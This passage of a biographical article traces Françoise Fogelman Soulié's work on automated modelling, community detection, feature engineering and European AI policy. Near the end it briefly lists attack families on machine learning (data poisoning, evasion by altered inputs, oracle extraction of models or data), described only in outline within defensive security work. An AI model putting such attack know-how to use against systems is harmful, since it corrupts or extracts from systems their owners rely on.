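N is the number of records and h measures how flexible the family of models is. With h = 50 and η = 0.05, the second term is about 0.19 for 10,000 records and 0.02 for a million. A program can order families of models from rigid to flexible and choose the one with the smallest total, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a model is too complicated. The bound is usually far too high to use directly, so modelling software often tests each model on records held back from training.

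This solves only part of the problem. If a firm wants to predict which customers will leave, and its records include the date each account closed, an automatic system may build a model that is nearly perfect on those records but useless for prediction. Testing on held-back records doesn't reveal the mistake, because they contain the closing date too. Someone who knows the data still has to decide which variables the model may use.

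KXEN also had a link with the old Orsay group through Neuristique, the company that sold the simulator Bottou and LeCun had written, from 1988 until 2003. Neuristique later developed TL/Prevision, a package that took data directly from a firm's databases and made predictions automatically. It was used to predict water demand and traffic and to optimise call centres. Neuristique licensed the technology to KXEN, and Bottou writes in *Neuristique s.a* that it "helped defining their initial view of the business". People sometimes overstate the link. One version, broader than Bottou's account, is that the core of KXEN's technology came from prediction tools built around the simulator.

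That supports the claim that TL/Prevision influenced KXEN, but not that it was KXEN's core. The evidence connecting the simulator to KXEN is weaker still, since Bottou doesn't say that KXEN used it. Vapnik also influenced both companies, and Bottou had worked with him at Bell Labs before starting TL/Prevision, so some of the resemblance may come from that shared influence.

TL/Prevision did share KXEN's aim of replacing a specialist's trial and error. It chose between models by racing them, testing all the candidates on more and more examples and dropping any that was clearly worse than the leader. In the simplest version of a race, the margin of uncertainty around an error rate after n tests, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

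ε = √[ln(40) / 2n]

If one model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the margins stop overlapping after about 740 tests, and the program can drop the worse model. After 100 tests each margin is still nearly 14 percentage points, so the program keeps both. Bottou used a refined version of this margin that accounts for how much the errors vary and so can end some races sooner.

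### Recommending products and detecting fraud

Her most detailed applied study from the KXEN years is "A case study in a recommender system based on purchase data", presented in 2011 at KDD, the leading data mining conference. She had co-edited the proceedings of the 2009 conference in Paris. Bruno Pradel was the first of the paper's eight authors. They used the purchase histories of customers at one store of a French home-improvement and building-supplies chain, and were developing a prototype to help the store's sales staff suggest products.

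Most researchers working on recommendation at the time tried to predict ratings, such as the number of stars a viewer would give a film. A shop has purchase records instead of ratings, and a missing purchase may mean that a customer dislikes the product, hasn't heard of it, or already owns one. Sales staff also need to know a few products that the customer is likely to buy soon, rather than how the customer would rate each product.

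Pradel and colleagues compared several collaborative-filtering algorithms, which recommend products based on other customers' behaviour. A simple form uses association rules. If 100 of 1,000 customers bought paint, 50 bought rollers and 40 bought both, a paint buyer has a 40 per cent chance of having bought a roller, against 5 per cent for customers in general. The program therefore suggests rollers to customers who have bought paint but not rollers. Matrix factorisation, another common form, describes each customer and each product by a short list of numbers and matches the two lists. It can connect products that nobody has yet bought together, but its suggestions are harder for a salesperson to explain.

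They found no ranking of the algorithms that held in every setting. Choices made in training and applying the models, and the use of business knowledge, could dramatically change how well each algorithm did and which one did best. So a firm can't safely pick an algorithm by its score on somebody else's data. This fits her case for automation, since a firm that must compare many models on its own records needs a cheap way to build them. But it also counts against leaving the specialist out, because business knowledge was one of the things that changed the results.

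In 2012 she and three co-authors published a paper on using social networks against bank-card fraud on the internet. An ordinary fraud model examines the amount, hour and place of one payment at a time. A network of cards and merchants can also show connections between payments. If 1 per cent of all cards have been used at a small shop, chance alone would put about two of 200 stolen cards there. If 60 of them had been used there, the shop is probably where the thieves got the card numbers, and the bank can watch the shop's other customers before any fraud appears on their cards. At a large retailer where half of all cards have been used, the count would be about 100 even if no numbers were stolen there, so the program has to compare each count with the one expected by chance.

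### TeraLab

After KXEN she worked with TeraLab, a shared computing platform for large datasets. Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT), a group of French engineering schools, set it up with GENES, a group of economics and statistics schools. They had won a 2012 government call for big-data projects, worth €5.6 million according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *TeraLab*. IMT's *Launch of the TeraLab Platform* dates the platform's inauguration to 4 February 2014.

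TeraLab was meant to save researchers and companies the cost of building their own systems. It offered several terabytes of working memory, hundreds of terabytes of storage, and software from small French suppliers. Firms don't like handing over their data, so for sensitive datasets TeraLab used technology from a secure-access centre that already let more than 600 French researchers work on confidential government records. The platform has since hosted over 60 projects, mainly in industry, healthcare and cybersecurity.

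Her role was probably advisory. The Innovator and the OECD both write that she joined the institute, but Tianjin University's *Big Data, an introduction* (2014), a notice for a talk she gave that November, describes her as an independent consultant and scientific adviser to TeraLab. At the time she was also responsible for big data on the scientific committee of the French national research agency.

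### The Tianjin years

Judging by the same notice, she probably took up her professorship at Tianjin University's School of Computer Software after the talk. She had left the post by July 2018, when The Innovator reported that she was running her own consultancy, Soulié Data Conseil.

Her connection with the school was older. *Towards Knowledge Structuring of Sensor Data Based on FCA and Ontology* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) lists her at KXEN's office in Suresnes, near Paris, alongside four co-authors from Tianjin. The paper is about describing sensor networks so that different systems can find and use them. Two of those co-authors, Wenhuan Lu and Jianguo Wei, later worked with her on social networks. Her joint papers with Tianjin researchers became frequent in 2017 and continued until 2020, after she had left.

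Most of these papers are about community detection, the task of dividing a network into groups whose members are closely connected. Di Jin and Dongxiao He were her main collaborators. Several of the papers use what people write as well as their links to others. Suppose someone has as many links to a group of biologists as to a group of chess players. If the biologists use the word "protein" 20 times as often as the chess players do, and the person uses it once, the odds are 20 to 1 that the person belongs with the biologists.

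Words like "research" or "game" are a problem for this method because several groups share them. A 2018 paper with Ge Zhang, Jin and others therefore separates general topics that related communities share from specialised topics that distinguish a single community. The model infers the communities and both levels of topic together, so it can also describe what each group is about. An expanded version in 2020 adds a third category for background words that carry little information about any topic.

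"Incorporating Network Embedding into Markov Random Field for Better Community Detection" (2019) uses only the links, and returns to an idea from her early career. Network embedding turns each member of a network into a point in space, and an ordinary clustering program then groups nearby points. But this program no longer sees the links, and it can put even important, well-connected members in the wrong group. Jin, Fogelman Soulié and their co-authors restored the links with a Markov random field, a model that gives each possible assignment an energy and looks for one with low energy. In general form:

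E = Σᵢ θᵢ(cᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the community of member i, θᵢ is the cost of that choice according to the embedding, and θᵢⱼ is a cost that depends on the communities of i and j together. Suppose the embedding gives a member a cost of 0.4 for community A and 0.6 for B, but five of the member's six contacts are in B and the other is in A. If each link between communities costs 0.1, A costs 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and B costs 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the member moves to B. On real networks, this correction made three existing embedding methods more accurate and corrected the placement of most of the misplaced important members.

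Her other main subject in Tianjin was automatic feature engineering, which continued KXEN's project of automating the specialist's work. A feature is a quantity that a model uses to make predictions, and specialists spend much of their time inventing better ones. For instance, a bank's records may contain a customer's debt and income, but the ratio of the two predicts default better than either. A program can't test every combination, because 100 columns and four arithmetic operations already give about 20,000 ways to combine two columns, and every new feature can be combined again.

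Jianyu Zhang, Jianye Hao and Fogelman Soulié treated the search as a problem of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Each action applies a transformation to the data, and the reward depends on how much the model's predictions improve. The program estimates the value Q of taking action a in situation s, and after each step moves that estimate towards:

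r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The reward just received is r, the new situation is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. This lets the program value steps that help only later. Taking the logarithm of income may improve nothing by itself, but if it allows another step worth 0.05 and γ is 0.9, it has a value of 0.045.

Their 2020 paper calls the system CAFEM. Its learner outperformed existing automatic methods on a large collection of datasets, with different kinds of prediction model. They also trained it on many datasets in advance, which made it learn faster on new ones and improved the results. The drawback is computing time, because the program has to train and test a model to find out whether a new feature is useful.

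Fogelman Soulié worked with Laiping Zhao and others on delays in large computing jobs, which end only when the slowest machine has finished. If each of 100 machines has a 99 per cent chance of finishing on time, the whole job has only a 37 per cent chance. The researchers tried to reduce the delays by coordinating decisions across several layers of the system and accounting for how tasks on the same machine interfere with one another.

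## Advising on AI policy in France, the EU and GPAI

Fogelman Soulié turned to AI policy around the time she left Tianjin, and did much of this work through Hub France IA. The association dates from 2017, according to ActuIA's *Hub France IA*. It brings companies, public bodies and schools together in working groups, publishes guides and position papers, and has mapped French AI start-ups since 2020. Hub France IA's *Uniting the national AI ecosystem* puts its membership in 2025 at more than 300, about twice the figure it gave in early 2023.

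She co-founded the Hub and is its scientific adviser. The June 2022 event profile *Ms Françoise Soulié* describes the adviser's job as helping small and medium-sized enterprises with AI projects.

### What she wanted in 2018

SMEs were also her main subject when she spoke to The Innovator in July 2018. She said that start-ups usually have the technology but may lack money, and that large groups can get the expertise they need, but that medium-sized firms don't have the skills and might not survive if their competitors adopt AI first. She estimated that SMEs provide about 70 per cent of French jobs, so even modest progress among them would matter. The Hub had started with large companies, and she planned a programme for SMEs that autumn.

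She thought governments were spending too much of their AI money on research and not enough on helping companies use the results. SMEs rarely apply for grants because they won't fill out thick application documents. She proposed "lighter six-month projects, with sandwiches," in which a team of five would get a room and continue only if they met their targets. Many would fail, and the few that succeeded would then get substantial funding.

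This approach has good odds when nobody can tell in advance which projects will work. With €3 million, a funder could pay for 20 trials at €50,000 each and keep €2 million for the successes. If each trial has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But six months is too short to design a chip or build a new research field, so a funder who judges every project at six months will drop slow ones that would have succeeded. That matters less for the projects she had in mind, which applied existing techniques in ordinary firms.

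She also wanted Europe to offer products with ethics built into them, as well as a law. A standard like those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would let European products carry a label, which she expected to give them a competitive advantage over unlabelled American and Chinese ones.

Fogelman Soulié had just been teaching in China and admired the government's national AI plan of July 2017. The plan set a direction for the country without issuing a call for proposals, and companies then had several ways to get very large funding. She observed that students had suddenly all decided to study AI, which shows that the Chinese state can redirect effort quickly, though not that it chose the right direction. She thought Europe had good engineers but no shared vision and nobody with the power to push one through, so any plan from Brussels would need support from below.

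### The EU expert group

She gave the interview a few weeks after joining the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's first meeting was scheduled for 27 June 2018 (European Commission, 2018). It started with 52 members and ended with 50. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question on the Commission's behalf, counted 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. She had said that Europe should make its policy independently of the large American companies, but the group included employees of Google and IBM.

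Its first product was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and technically robust, and list seven requirements. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had listed ten, which the group then reorganised.

The draft proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI", which is close to what Fogelman Soulié had said five months earlier. But she also said in the interview that the idea was already on the Commission's list, and the draft carries a notice that it doesn't bind individual members. No known document credits her with a particular passage in any of the group's work.

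In June 2019 the group published 33 policy and investment recommendations. They cover society, the private sector, the public sector and research, according to Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* singled out the proposals for risk-based governance, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and for a review of existing European laws. The group also wanted to ban the mass scoring of individuals.

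Some of the criticism came from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group. Access Now complained that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights, and wanted concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year so that it could test the guidelines with companies and other organisations. This led to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, a checklist that turns the requirements into questions. Developers and users of AI answer these themselves, so a completed list is not a certificate. The group's last document applied its recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, and its mandate ended the same month.

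The European Commission states that the seven requirements guided its later legislation. The preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, supports this by citing the guidelines by name. Most of the requirements have a counterpart in the Act, although the strictest obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Counterpart in the AI Act |
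|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to supervise and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data; separate EU law covers privacy |
| Transparency | Instructions for users; chatbots must disclose that they are machines |
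| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must examine training data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Logs, technical documentation and quality management |

The Act also bans social scoring, which is narrower than the ban the group proposed but aims at the same practice.

### Bias, nudging and feedback loops

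Her fullest publication on ethics is the chapter "AI & Human Values" (2021), based on a session she chaired in October 2019 at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris. She wrote it with two of the speakers, Laurence Devillers and Ricardo Baeza-Yates. "AI & Human Values" argues that AI systems produce many kinds of inequality, some of them harmful, and that building human values into AI raises questions researchers have not yet answered. The chapter summarises what five speakers said, so its arguments are not hers alone.

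Biased data is one source of inequality, and a feedback loop can make the bias permanent. The chapter draws on work by Kate Crawford (another of the speakers) and two colleagues. They found that some American police forces had fed predictive policing systems records from periods of unlawful or biased policing.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. If a program then assigns patrols in proportion to the records, and officers record crime only where they patrol, next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, which will seem to confirm the prediction. If the program instead sends 80 per cent of patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the figures will become 80 and 20, although both districts still have the same amount of crime.

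Fairness is also difficult because reasonable definitions of it can conflict. The chapter cites a proof of this by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose a bank's risk ratings mean the same thing for groups A and B, in that half of the applicants rated high-risk in each group would default, as would a tenth of those rated low-risk. The bank rates 500 of 1,000 people in group A as high-risk, and 100 of 1,000 in group B. In group A, 700 people would repay, and the bank wrongly rates 250 of them, or 36 per cent, as high-risk. In group B, it wrongly rates 50 of the 860 who would repay, or 6 per cent, as high-risk. When groups default at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no rating can both mean the same thing for each group and give equal treatment to the people who would repay.

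Nudging means steering people's choices through the way the options are presented. The best-known nudge is the default option. In an organ donation experiment cited in the chapter, 42 per cent of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. Devillers studies whether talking machines can nudge people in a similar way. A chatbot could adapt its nudges to each user, who might never notice them.

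### GPAI and help for smaller firms

In 2020 Fogelman Soulié became co-chair of the working group on innovation and commercialisation at GPAI, the intergovernmental AI partnership. The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* describes the group's task as helping to turn research into products, "with a special focus on SMEs". Her first co-chair was Jean-François Gagné, founder of the Canadian company Element AI, who had sat with her on the EU expert group. They led 30 experts from 15 countries, according to the OECD's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (published online in 2025 but probably dating from November 2020). Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, a national programme, later replaced Gagné.

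The group's reports, published every year from 2020 to 2023, covered intellectual property, AI in farming, standard contracts for sharing data and models, and ways to regulate AI without blocking innovation. The reports did not need government approval, so they represent the experts' views and not GPAI's. GPAI joined the OECD's work on AI in mid-2024.

According to the OECD's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025), GPAI's SME committee found that smaller firms had trouble finding suppliers they could trust, understanding what AI could do for them, and getting guidance on strategy. The committee designed a website, which each country could adapt, where suppliers could list their products once an administrator had approved them. The diagnosis resembles the one Fogelman Soulié gave in 2018, although the report's summary doesn't mention her. However, a website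 helps only firms that go looking for AI, and she had warned that many SMEs had no idea what it was.

Later figures support her concern about SMEs. The European Commission's *Stratégie pour l'application de l'IA* (2025), published in October, reported that 13.5 per cent of EU firms and 12.6 per cent of SMEs used AI. The figures come from a 2024 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which also found that 41 per cent of large firms used it. A year later, Eurostat found that 17 per cent of small firms and 55 per cent of large ones did. Small firms were adopting AI quickly but were still far behind large ones. The survey excludes businesses with fewer than ten employees.

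These numbers don't show that a lack of skills is the main cause, or that short projects would help. Some small firms may simply have less to gain from AI. The Commission has nevertheless moved towards her position on funding. Its 2025 strategy directs about €1 billion to the use of AI in particular industries and the public sector, with SMEs as a priority. But the money comes from existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, and she had doubted that the procedures of such programmes could ever suit small firms.

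### Is a trust label a commercial advantage?

Her hope that an ethical label would help European companies is harder to assess, though a standard economic argument supports it. Suppose buyers would pay €100 for a trustworthy program and €40 for an untrustworthy one, but can't tell which is which. If half of the programs are trustworthy, buyers will offer about €70. A company then can't profit from a trustworthy program that costs €80 a copy to produce. With a label that buyers believe, it can charge €100 and earn €20 a copy.

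But certification costs money. If it costs €100,000, the maker must sell 5,000 copies to pay for it. A multinational can afford that more easily than a start-up, so the label may protect the large American companies she wanted Europe to compete with.

Europe can't reserve the label for its own companies either. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, so high-risk American systems will need the same CE mark of conformity as European ones. ISO published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are both certified under it. The standard assesses how an organisation manages AI rather than whether a particular product is ethical, so it is not quite the label she had in mind.

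In December 2022 Hub France IA and partner associations published a survey of 113 start-ups and 15 venture-capital investors on the draft AI Act. Half of the start-ups thought the Act would slow innovation, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. Eleven of the 15 investors expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. The survey is weak evidence of the law's effects, because the respondents were predicting the results of an unfinished text and the associations represent companies with an interest in lighter rules. But it does show that few of the firms she hoped to help saw the rules as a selling point.

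Hub France IA's *Position paper sur l’orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023) contains the best available reply. It cites the survey's warning but still defends the idea that trust is an advantage. Fogelman Soulié is the first of four people named for the Hub at the end. The paper argues that checks on high-risk systems could make the EU a trusted third party and would build the expert group's principles into products "by design". It adds that applying the law to foreign companies would give European ones an advantage, presumably because European companies would design for the rules from the start while others had to adapt.

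The paper supports limiting the burden on small firms through lower penalties and priority access to supervised trials of new systems. It also recommends lighter duties for start-ups that build general-purpose models, since developers can't foresee every use of such a model. A working group wrote the paper together, so it links Fogelman Soulié to the general position but not to any one proposal.

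The paper also called for harmonised standards, technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies with the law. They matter most to small firms, which can't afford to work out for themselves what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

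Other parts of the Act are further along. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But the CE mark for high-risk systems is the closest thing in the Act to her label, and there are still no sales figures to show whether buyers will pay more for systems that carry it.

Some within the Hub have since expressed doubts about relying on rules. *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, an April 2026 Hub paper by Cronel, Epalle and colleagues, describes Europe as a legislator without an industry, able to set norms but lacking the capacity to act on them. The paper does not name Fogelman Soulié as an author, reviewer or contributor.

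### AI security and her recent work

Her most recent policy work concerns attacks on AI systems. Campus Cyber, a centre near Paris where companies and state agencies work together on cybersecurity, ran a group on AI from May 2021 to December 2023. A 2022 event profile lists her as a co-chair of AI working groups there. Campus Cyber's *AI and cybersecurity* doesn't name the group's leaders, but it lists what the group produced, including a version of the French government's risk-analysis method adapted to AI.

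The group sorted attacks on machine learning into three families:

- Poisoning corrupts the data from which a system learns.
- Evasion alters an input so that the system misreads it, for example by changing a few pixels so that a 4 passes for a 9.
- Oracle attacks question a finished system repeatedly to extract information about the model or its training data.

New groups took over in 2024, and Hub France IA became responsible for the one on attacks. Hub France IA's *AI Security* names Fogelman Soulié and General Patrick Perrot of the Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, as the group's co-leaders. The resulting white paper, Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), credits her as one of four coordinators and as a proofreader. The group planned a further version for autumn 2026, with a method for estimating what an attack would cost an organisation.

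In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, she moderated a panel on what might come after large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The account in Hub France IA's *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (2025) doesn't include her opinion. She is not known to have commented on loss of control of AI or on catastrophic risk.
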